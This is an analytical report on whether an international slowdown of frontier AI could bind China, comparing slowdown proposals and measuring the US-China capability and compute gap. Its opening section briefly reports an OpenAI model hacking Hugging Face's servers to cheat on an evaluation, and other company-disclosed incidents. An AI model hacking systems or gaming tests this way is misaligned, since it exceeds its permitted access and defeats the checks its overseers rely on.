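# Would an international slowdown of AI bind China and other states outside it, and what would it do to relative capability?

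## The proposal to slow AI and the objection that China would not

An international slowdown of AI is an arrangement under which several countries develop the most advanced AI systems more slowly than they otherwise would. Proposals range from a limit on how fast companies may improve their models to a full stop. Supporters mostly want time to check that new systems do what their developers intend, and time for governments to respond to what those systems can do. The usual objection is that China would not slow down. The United States and China are the two leading AI powers, and no higher authority governs them both. If American companies held back while Chinese companies did not, the American advantage would shrink and might disappear.

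In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models. No major developer stopped. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them and nobody could say what the extra time was for. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong, because researchers can study plenty of real misbehaviour in current models.

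### How the dispute became urgent in 2026

By the summer of 2026 AI systems were doing a growing share of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and Amodei judged that this had made progress drastically faster. In July an OpenAI model hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, to cheat on an evaluation. Hajdari's *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) describes the disclosure of the hack as the shock that preceded the employees' appeal to Washington. Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own. According to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, both companies paused training on their new models, strengthened their safeguards and then largely resumed training.

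On 28 July more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and they asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The request was smaller than many headlines implied. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorsed the statement and described it as preparation for future coordination that did not call for a change of pace now. The number of signatories later passed 1,300, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, though neither adopted a formal pause.

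The heads of the companies went further on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours, Amodei published his essay, Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would first give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, especially China. Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting. David Sacks, a former Trump official, responded the same day with the standard objection that slowing down lets adversaries catch up, and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to begin without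 waiting for the government.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of AI talks with China, had in effect already replied at a public event on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He also warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported. President Trump posted on 14 September that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that "Whoever wins AI, wins!" Both of Trump's lines appear in *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), along with the Chinese Foreign Ministry's complaint of American "fear-mongering".

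Talks and voluntary promises in the autumn did not lead to a slowdown. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". In November, Bessent described a dialogue with China in which the two governments exchange practices for testing models and tell each other about serious incidents. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

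The administration does interfere with the companies in other ways. Fortune (2026) reported that over the summer, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks, and government officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Those measures controlled who could use finished models. Because of China, the administration refuses to limit how fast companies build new ones, which is what a slowdown would do.

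### What it means to bind a state that has not agreed

The debate uses a small vocabulary, often loosely. The basic terms are these:

- *Frontier AI* means the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time, including those that their developers have not released.
- *Compute* means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI systems.
- A *pacing constraint* is a rule or commitment that makes the development of frontier AI slower than it would otherwise be, up to a full pause.
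- *Matching* is a rival's adoption of an equivalent restraint, whether by treaty or by its own decision.
- *Asymmetric compliance* is a situation in which one state keeps to a restraint and its rival does not. The rival may never have agreed, which everyone can see, or it may have agreed and be cheating, which somebody has to discover.
- A *non-participating state* is one that has not accepted the restraint and has no legal duty under it.
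- *Relative capability* is how one state's AI compares with another's, as distinct from how capable either is in absolute terms. Two states that slow down together both give up absolute capability for a while, and may give up no relative capability at all.
- The *lead* is the time, in months, since the leading state had the capability that the following state has now. If the best Chinese model could do today what the best American model could do in the spring, the lead would be roughly the time since the spring.

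A government can pass a law that limits the pace of AI development at every company in its territory, but no one can impose such a limit on a government in the same way. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state, meaning one that is not a party to it, without that state's consent. Article 35 adds that a third state takes on an obligation only if the parties intend this and the state accepts it expressly and in writing. The main way a treaty rule can bind a state without such consent is by becoming customary international law, which Article 38 does not prevent. A rule becomes custom only when states broadly follow it and regard it as legally required, and no such practice exists for the pace of AI development. Even if a custom did form, a state that persistently objected during its formation could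 usually avoid being bound.

A treaty between the United States and its allies would leave China as free as before, however many countries signed. "Binding" a non-participant can only mean persuading it, pressing it or physically limiting it. Persuasion appeals to what its government wants, for instance by offering inspections in exchange for inspections. Pressure, through sanctions or market access, makes it more expensive to continue. Physical limits restrict what the state can do, regardless of what its government wants. The main existing example is the American system of *export controls*, government limits on selling or renting out advanced chips, chip-making equipment or related services abroad. Proposals often combine these approaches. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), for example, argues that the United States should pursue coordination with China on safety while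 keeping export controls in place. The controls might, however, make China harder to persuade.

### Four outcomes and two ways to read them

Reduce the matter to two states that each either slow down or advance, and there are four possible outcomes.

| | China slows | China advances |
|---|---|---|
| **The US slows** | Both gain time for safety work; relative capability changes little | The American lead shrinks and may reverse; the US alone bears the cost of restraint |
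| **The US advances** | The American lead grows; China alone bears the cost of restraint | The race goes on from the present gap; neither gains time |

"Changes little" in the first cell assumes a limit on the speed of AI progress. Under a common cap on capability, the follower could keep advancing until it reached the cap and caught up with the leader.

A government's best choice depends on how it and its rival rank these outcomes. Suppose each would most like to advance while the other slows, then for both to slow, then for both to race, and would least like to slow alone. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by advancing whether or not China slows, and the same is true for China, so both race even though they would prefer to slow together. Reassurance doesn't help, because certainty that the rival will stop only makes advancing more attractive. An agreement holds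 only if something changes the ranking, such as a large and prompt enough penalty or the prospect of losing future cooperation that both sides value.

If the top two places are swapped, so that each government prefers a joint slowdown even to advancing alone, the result is what game theorists call an assurance game. Each state's best choice is to do what the other does, so there are two stable results, a shared slowdown and a shared race. States race in this game because they fear that the other will. An agreement therefore depends mainly on *verification*, the means by which parties check that others keep to it, and punishment matters less. A government still needs a good deal of confidence that the other will slow too before it slows, and the worse it would be to slow alone, the more confidence it needs.

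Commentators usually describe the problem of slowing AI as a prisoner's dilemma, mostly among companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the phrase to American labs, each of which would be at a disadvantage if it slowed alone. In China, 闻乐's *OpenAI和Anthropic罕见联手* (2026), an article about the rare alliance of OpenAI and Anthropic, interpreted the July letter as an attempt to break the same dilemma. Companies have a way out that states lack, because a government can order all the companies to slow at once.

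How a state ranks these outcomes depends on what it expects to gain from getting ahead. If frontier AI promises decisive power that its owner can control, advancing alone is the best outcome and the dilemma is real. Advancing alone looks worse if the leader is likely to lose control of what it builds or have it stolen. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue for the second view without using the game theorists' term. They write that mass unemployment, AI-assisted terrorism and rogue agents would hurt both countries whichever of them built the system, and that a state that raced ahead would soon see its secrets leak to its rival. Each therefore has a reason to stop if it can inspect the other. They expect the political will to appear once advanced AI has visibly destabilised societies, so their argument concerns what governments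 would come to want and is poor evidence of what they want now. The second view also has to hold for both governments, because a government that would stop if reassured has no reason to do so if the other would advance regardless.

American officials have so far given evidence for each reading. Bessent's statement "because the Chinese won't pause" fits an assurance game, since it makes American conduct depend on Chinese conduct and leaves open what the United States would do if China did pause. The Center for American Progress saw that this left room for a mutual pause, but also allowed that Chinese cooperation might not change the American calculation at all. Trump's "Whoever wins AI, wins!" fits a prisoner's dilemma, in which the prize is worth taking whatever the rival does. Bessent's remark that "nothing else would matter" after a Chinese victory fits both games, because falling behind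 alone is the worst outcome in each.

### Two questions inside one objection

Opponents of a slowdown have to show both that China would not stop and that a state that slowed alone would lose more than it gained. Either claim could be true without the other. If China carried on but a short delay did little harm to the American position, the United States could slow alone and keep the safety benefit at home. If China would probably slow down too but a wrong guess would mean disaster, a careful government would still refuse until it had strong verification.

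The cost depends heavily on how large the slowdown is, and the two sides are closer on this than the September headlines suggested. Bessent rejected a pause, and Amodei also considers one infeasible and undesirable. Amodei accepts that the China objection has force. Berkowitz quotes him as writing that democracies can slow only within the lead that American companies hold, and that Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed any further. The two sides still disagree about whether that limit leaves any room to slow down. Amodei thinks it does, and says that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice relatively little strategic advantage. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) set that line from the essay beside his comparison with Cold War missile caps. Sacks's warning that rivals would "catch up" blurs the difference between narrowing the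 American lead and overtaking the American companies.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) grants that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what it means to lead in AI, including on which capabilities, by how much and for how long. A marginal advantage in models does not obviously lead to military domination, because manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. These are good questions, but they do not show that the United States would lose little by slowing down.

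An assessment has to begin with the terms of the proposal, because a limit on training and a limit on chips constrain different actors. Next comes the size of the present gap, which on Amodei's own test determines how much the United States can safely slow down. The assessment should then use Beijing's conduct and earlier agreements between rivals to judge whether China would match a slowdown. If it would not, the next step is to estimate how quickly the US lead would shrink and when a smaller lead would become a strategic disadvantage. If it signed, the danger would shift to a secret breach that left too little time to respond. States that stay outside need separate treatment. The terms that would protect a complying state come last, because drafting them requires knowing which of these dangers is the serious one.

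## Establishing what a proposal limits and whom it binds

People use "slowdown" to mean a promise by a few companies, a bill in Congress or a treaty that might last decades. The objection about China means something different in each case, so a reader needs to answer four questions about a proposal before judging it. Whom does it bind? Does it limit the compute used for training, research, the use of AI to do AI research, or only the release of finished models? What starts and ends the limit? Does the limit depend on what other countries do?

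A slowdown proposal might take effect only once China signs, or it might have American companies slow down on their own and speed up again when Chinese companies get too close to catching up. Four proposals from the past thirteen months vary widely in what they limit and whom they bind.

### Limits on American companies alone

The companies that called for pacing in September have not agreed on what to limit. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) lists some candidates: thresholds for what models can do, or rules on how companies allocate computing power or divide resources between running current models and developing new ones. Key companies have at least committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Outsiders could then see how fast a company was moving,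 but access alone would not slow it down.

A rule that fixes the share of compute companies can use for research produces a one-time delay. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, give the example of requiring companies to use 80% of their compute for customers and 20% for research and development. Suppose, for illustration, that a company now uses 60% of its compute for research and that its total compute doubles every year. The rule would cut its research compute to a third, but after about 1.6 doublings, or roughly 19 months, the company would have as much research compute as before, and that compute would keep growing at the old rate. To hold growth down for longer, the rule would have to cap the total amount or tighten the share every year.

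Companies can choose to start a voluntary limit, and any of them can end it by leaving. Leicht points out that not all of the frontier industry supports one, and that a single major developer outside the consensus would leave almost as much risk as before. The companies also need the government to remove legal barriers to coordination, since some people argue that the president could use antitrust law to stop them. The limit doesn't require China's consent, but it does depend on China's progress, because Amodei would have democracies slow down only within their companies' lead.

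A law could bind a company that refuses to cooperate. On 19 November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, describes mandatory safety frameworks and incident reports for frontier developers, civil penalties, and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Targeted News Service reported that the sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December.

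*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the first bill to tackle pacing directly. It would allow CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing, to make companies set and observe limits on how fast the capabilities of their frontier models grow, or on the resources that go into building them. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim reads as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Compute and other inputs are fairly easy to count, but a limit on them loosens as researchers learn to get more out of the same chips. A limit on capabilities doesn't have that weakness, but someone has to measure capabilities well enough to enforce it.

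The clause itself sets no limit. It would let CAISI demand a severe bound, a trivial one or none at all. Most of the bill's measures would start 18 months after passage, although the emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately. The bill is a discussion draft and is unlikely to pass by January 2027, but if it did, most of it would take effect in July 2028. Hashim and colleagues describe nothing that would make the bounds conditional on China's conduct, though a regulator could consider Chinese progress when setting them.

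### Agreements that need China from the start

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, wants a halt and has drafted a treaty for one, which appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and the paper argues that developers are not on track to learn how to control it before they build it. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. The coalition would try to bring in every other country, and its tools for states that stayed out would include sanctions and export controls.

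The main limit applies to training runs, the computations that produce a model. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. The draft has these thresholds:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, the treaty bans new training runs.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs the coalition's approval and has to accept monitoring.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no approval.

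The ban would start well below the current frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, whose trained parameters anyone can download, took about five times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but no developer in the coalition could legally train a successor on a similar scale.

Another rule bans concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 running at half its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic performs about 10^15 operations per second, so 16 of them would need roughly two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only about a week to reach 10^22. An unmonitored cluster of legal size is therefore a poor way to break the ban on large runs, but it could easily carry out runs that require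 approval. The coalition would have to rely on other kinds of evidence to detect those.

Limits on compute are not enough for a halt, because better algorithms produce more capable models from the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or that would make the treaty harder to verify. They acknowledge that by the time a treaty came into effect, a model trained at the limit of 10^24 operations might be much more capable than one trained with the same compute today. Parties could change the thresholds during negotiations or afterwards. The halt has no end date and would last until development could go ahead safely, which they say might take decades.

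Plan A is less severe and has a timetable. It is a detailed story about what governments should do, written by the AI Futures Project, the research group that Kokotajlo heads. In the July launch post, *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) explained that the superintelligence in their story would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments, and that the plan delays it by ten years. In the full scenario, also titled *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project states that the plan is a recommendation, not a forecast of what governments will do, although the group offers the deal's effects as predictions.

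The United States and China make their deal in 2029. Between 2030 and 2035, developers may build systems up to about the level of top human experts. A formal pause begins in 2035 so that researchers can work on safety, and development towards superintelligence restarts in 2040. News reports tend to omit part of this timeline. Semafor described the group as advocating a "temporary pause" of frontier research, which fits 2035 to 2040 but not the earlier period, when companies continue to improve their models under supervision.

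During that earlier period, Plan A would mainly limit automated AI research. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists the plan's four principles, the first of which is a ban on rapid "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. Progress would then continue at closer to its historical pace. Developers would also have to publish what happens in the data centres where they train frontier models, including model designs and training methods, while data centres that serve customers could remain private. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the chips the other had added since signing.

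Under Plan A, publication is supposed to lead to further limits, because once every government can see how models are trained, governments bargain over which practices to ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, quotes a scene in which Xi Jinping agrees to ban one practice "if the US does too" and regulators work out the details. It objects that this process only channels the "well-informed brute exercise of force", because a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, decides what counts as unsafe. The objection is reasonable, and it also matters in practice. A government that signed Plan A would know how the parties would set limits on training but not what all of those limits would be, whereas a signatory of the draft treaty would know from the first day that it could not train above 10^24 FLOP.

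| | Voluntary restraint | SAFE AI Act draft | Draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom it binds** | Companies that choose to take part | Frontier developers under US law | The US, China and every state that joins | The US and China first, then the wider world |
| **What it limits** | Not yet agreed | Growth in capabilities or inputs, if CAISI so decides; deployment of dangerous models | Training above 10^24 FLOP; research towards superintelligence | Automated AI research; unsafe training practices; all further advances during the pause |
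| **What starts it** | The companies' own decision | An act of Congress; most measures 18 months later | A US–Chinese agreement | A US–Chinese deal, in 2029 in the scenario |
| **What ends it** | Any company can leave | CAISI can relax a bound; Congress can repeal the law | A judgement that development is safe, possibly after decades | Pause from 2035; restart in 2040 |
| **Dependence on China** | On its progress, in Amodei's version | None required | On its consent | On its consent |

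### How the China objection applies to each

Under voluntary restraint or the SAFE AI Act, American companies would slow down whether or not Chinese companies did, so the objection applies directly to both. If China carries on, the American lead shrinks, and the remaining dispute is over how much and how soon. The companies or CAISI could loosen the limit if Chinese developers came close, but they would have to notice in time and could not recover the months already lost.

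The draft treaty and Plan A take effect only after China agrees. Scher and colleagues insist on this because they estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If Beijing refused to sign, American companies would continue. The objection that China won't stop is therefore a reason to think these plans will never begin, rather than a reason to think they would leave the United States exposed.

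An opponent of the draft treaty or Plan A needs a different argument. The familiar one is that China would sign and then cheat. A less familiar one is that the United States would lose its lead even if China complied fully. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the costs of their treaty. The AI Futures Project intends that loss under Plan A. It wants dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the frontier because it fears that a single leader would end up with the world's only superintelligent systems and with power that nobody could check. Such a joint slowdown would greatly change relative capability, which gives people who regard the American lead as the main protection against China good reason to oppose Plan A even with perfect compliance, and gives those who fear a monopoly on superintelligence good reason to support it.

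The two groups of proposals overlap, because supporters of a treaty often want domestic limits first. The paper with the draft treaty includes a staged route to that treaty. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match the rules, partly because he believes Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. If he is wrong about that, the domestic stage carries all the risk of slowing down alone, even though the final goal is a treaty. Each stage of a staged plan therefore needs its own assessment, including what happens if the next stage never comes.

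### Domestic rules described as international, and release rules described as slowdowns

An American law would bind only developers within reach of American courts, though supporters and critics both sometimes treat such a law as if it were global. Beyer, for example, called the SAFE AI outline a roadmap to a safer AI future "for the country and the world". The world might benefit from the law, and other governments might copy it. It could also affect a Chinese company that wanted to sell its models in the United States, but it could not stop that company from training a model in Hangzhou. The second step of Amodei's plan, common limits for companies in democratic countries, would be international but would still leave out China.

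A limit on release does not stop development, and confusing the two is the other common mistake. The MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. While waiting, the company could still use the model to write code and run experiments for its successor. AI systems now do a growing share of that work, so the unreleased model may matter most for the pace of progress. The SAFE AI Act draft goes further by having government evaluators test models before internal deployment as well as before public release. A limit on development can shrink a country's lead, but a limit on release can help preserve it by keeping the newest models away from foreign developers who would learn from their outputs.

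A bill can also use the words "slow down" without limiting how fast companies develop AI. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to "slow down, suspend or shut down" models that pose serious risks, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The phrase refers to a particular system that has become dangerous, so a company could comply fully and still develop its next model as fast as it liked.

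A California bill, SB 27, makes the opposite choice. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues advised one of the bill's co-sponsors and strongly support it. Their paper, *Analyzing SB 27* (2026), describes two limits that would begin on 1 April 2027. The bill would cap the share of compute that the largest developers may use for frontier research. It would also impose a waiting period after each change to a frontier model, during which the developer could immediately sell access to the model but could not use it to automate frontier research. The limits would apply to companies that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the level at which the draft treaty would ban training.

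## Measuring the gap between American and Chinese AI

A limit that binds only American companies puts the American lead at risk, so the harm it could do depends on the size of that lead. Estimates published in 2026 run from a couple of weeks to nine months. Scott Bessent said in April that the lead might be as short as three to six months, according to China Services Info. In July the Beijing company Moonshot unveiled its Kimi K3 model, and the headline of the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks. In November Dan Wang estimated the lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

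These estimates rest on different tests taken in different months. They are also easy to confuse with *catch-up time*, the number of months a follower would need to reach the leader if the leader stopped. If the United States stopped with a six-month lead, China might need more than six months to catch up, because it would have nobody ahead to learn from.

### Preference ratings

The gap is smallest when people are asked which answer they prefer. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the performance gap "has effectively closed" (quoted in Business Today, 2026). Hajdari reported that in March the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, led the top Chinese one, Dola-Seed 2.0, by 39 points, or 2.7%.

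Ratings of this kind come from sites such as Arena, where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical procedure then turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. A model rated d points above another should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests. With a 39-point lead, the American model should win 56% of the time, so voters would still prefer the Chinese model in 44% of contests.

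The 2.7% figure means very little, because it is 39 points divided by a rating of roughly 1,450 on a scale whose zero is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the gap would fall to 1.6% with no change in the votes. Hajdari's article also gives a gap of more than 1,300 points in May 2023. At that gap, the best Chinese model would have won about one contest in 1,800. Somebody probably mistook one model's rating for the difference between two. The gap did shrink, but almost certainly not from 1,300 points to 39.

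Even a correct preference rating is weak evidence about the lead. Both models answer many of people's questions well, so voters often choose based on tone and layout. Those preferences matter to a company selling a chatbot, but much less to a government that wants to know which country will first have AI that can do research or break into networks.

### Converting index points into months

Stanford also found that American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since early 2025. By contrast, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that every frontier model since 2023 was American. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with known answers, by estimating how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. Chinese models trailed American ones on this index by four to 14 months, with an average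 of seven.

A gap in points can be turned into months if the speed of the frontier is known. By Epoch's reckoning the best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. The conversion is then:

months = (gap in points ÷ 14) × 12

A gap of seven points is therefore six months. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are a common stand-in for Chinese AI because the strongest of them have mostly been Chinese. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open-weight model was five points behind the best closed model on 1 September 2026. At the same rate, five points is 4.3 months.

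Converting points to months doesn't always give the same lag as Epoch AI's own count. Epoch found that since January the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of 8 points and four months. At 14 points a year, 8 points should be nearly seven months. Part of the difference could come from the frontier moving faster this year than its longer average. The rest could come from Epoch's method, which counts back to the first closed model that scored at least as well. Closed models improve in jumps. If the best closed score jumps from 160 to 166 and an open model scores 161 two months later, the count gives a lag of two months, although the remaining five points are worth more than four months at the usual pace. Counting back shows when the public could first use an American model at least as good. Converting points is less sensitive to release dates but assumes a steady trend.

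Mozilla also estimated the lag using data from METR, an evaluation group that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. For closed models, that length doubles every 5.5 months. Mozilla estimates that open models lag by 4.4 months, so closed models can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. The difference is noticeable when assigning a day's work to an agent but hardly matters for drafting an email.

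### The newest Chinese models

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest Chinese model with a recent and consistent measurement. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the testing company Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps the same scale over time. On 3 December, Kimi scored 337 and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An American model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier, so the American lead was about three months.

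The same scores can also be used to convert the gap from points into time. Raschka also reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached at least 323 points 177 days before 3 December. The American frontier rose by at most 45 points over that period, or about a quarter of a point a day. At that rate, the 31 points between Kimi and the leader represent at least 122 days, or four months. The current scores therefore give a gap of three months by counting back and four or slightly more by converting points into time.

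The lag also depends on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November and 93 days by 3 December, and it will keep growing by a day each day until a better Chinese model comes out. A lag measured on release day therefore shows the follower at its closest to the leader. Raschka's other release-day figures include 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model.

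In July, some commentators underestimated the gap because they judged China by one release, Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) compared K3 with earlier estimates of a six to 12 month lead and suggested that the lead had collapsed. K3 had finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking, but Opus 4.8 had stopped being Anthropic's flagship in June, and on Raschka's measure K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute was right that K3 upset the conventional figure of six to eight months, but a gap of three months does not support his report's title, "China has caught up in frontier AI".

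In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro similarly beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a second Artificial Analysis scale, the Intelligence Index, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives its score as 55. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that by 4 December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index. A model can therefore beat a well-known American model without reaching the frontier. Artificial Analysis also changes the tests in the Intelligence Index between versions, so a gap from September cannot be directly compared with one from December.

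Comparisons of open-weight models leave out closed Chinese models. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November without publishing its weights and claims that it rivals the best American systems. A company's claim about its own product is weak evidence, but if it is even partly right, China's lag is shorter than the lag measured from open-weight models.

### Tests that put China further behind

The main American government evaluation found a much longer gap. In April, CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models on a suite of benchmarks and put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek V4 was a strong Chinese model at the time, but the result is now eight months old, and both Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro came out later. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, which is a reason to compare its result with others. The result was not an outlier when CAISI published it, since Epoch's long-run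 average gap is seven months.

The lag also varies by subject. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached in hacking and cyber defence six to seven months earlier. A government worried about cyberattacks should use that figure rather than the general average.

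Companies can also tune a model to do well on well-known tests, deliberately or by training on pages that contain the answers. *How far behind are open models?* checked for this with 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, so developers could not have seen the questions. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Tuning may not explain all of the difference, because the private tests may also cover different skills. The lags may have changed for the newest models, but public benchmarks probably still understate them.

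### The gap in compute

The American advantage in compute is much larger, though its size depends on the measure. The electricity figures below come from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), and the others come from Epoch AI. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power capacity of all data centres, end of 2026 | 56 GW | over 24 GW | about 2 to 1 |
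| Share of the world's AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 7 to 1 |
| One very large site | Colossus 2: about 1.1 million H100-equivalents | Horinger: 81,000 | 14 to 1 |
| AI compute produced in 2026 by the main chip designer | Nvidia | Huawei | about 25 to 1 |

The first row includes data centres that do no AI work, and a gigawatt yields less computation when the chips are less efficient. Everlyn and colleagues point out that published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15. Electricity is a poor measure of AI strength, but it does show that a shortage of power is not what holds China back.

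In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units in satellite photographs of the site in Inner Mongolia and estimated that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers. They then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips probably filled the buildings, allowing four months between sale and use. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older ones, with one building not yet running. The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even at the top of that range, Horinger would have about an eighth of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee.

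The 14-to-1 ratio between Colossus 2 and Horinger does not directly measure the gap between the two countries, which could be smaller if China has many mid-sized sites. But the size of each country's largest campus does limit the largest single training job it can easily run, and Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest data centre had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024. By that measure, China's biggest sites are a little over two years behind.

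For each nation as a whole, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the United States 72% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%, including chips that China makes itself, a ratio of about 7 to 1. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data, adds that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker on average. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at 9 to 1. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's AI compute grows about 3.3-fold a year. If the American stock has grown at that rate, the United States had China's present amount about 20 months ago on the 7-to-1 ratio and 22 months ago on Parrack's.

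Smuggling makes China's total compute uncertain. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of the country's compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, China's total would be nearly 50% larger than at the median. Counting only the chips inside China also misses those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

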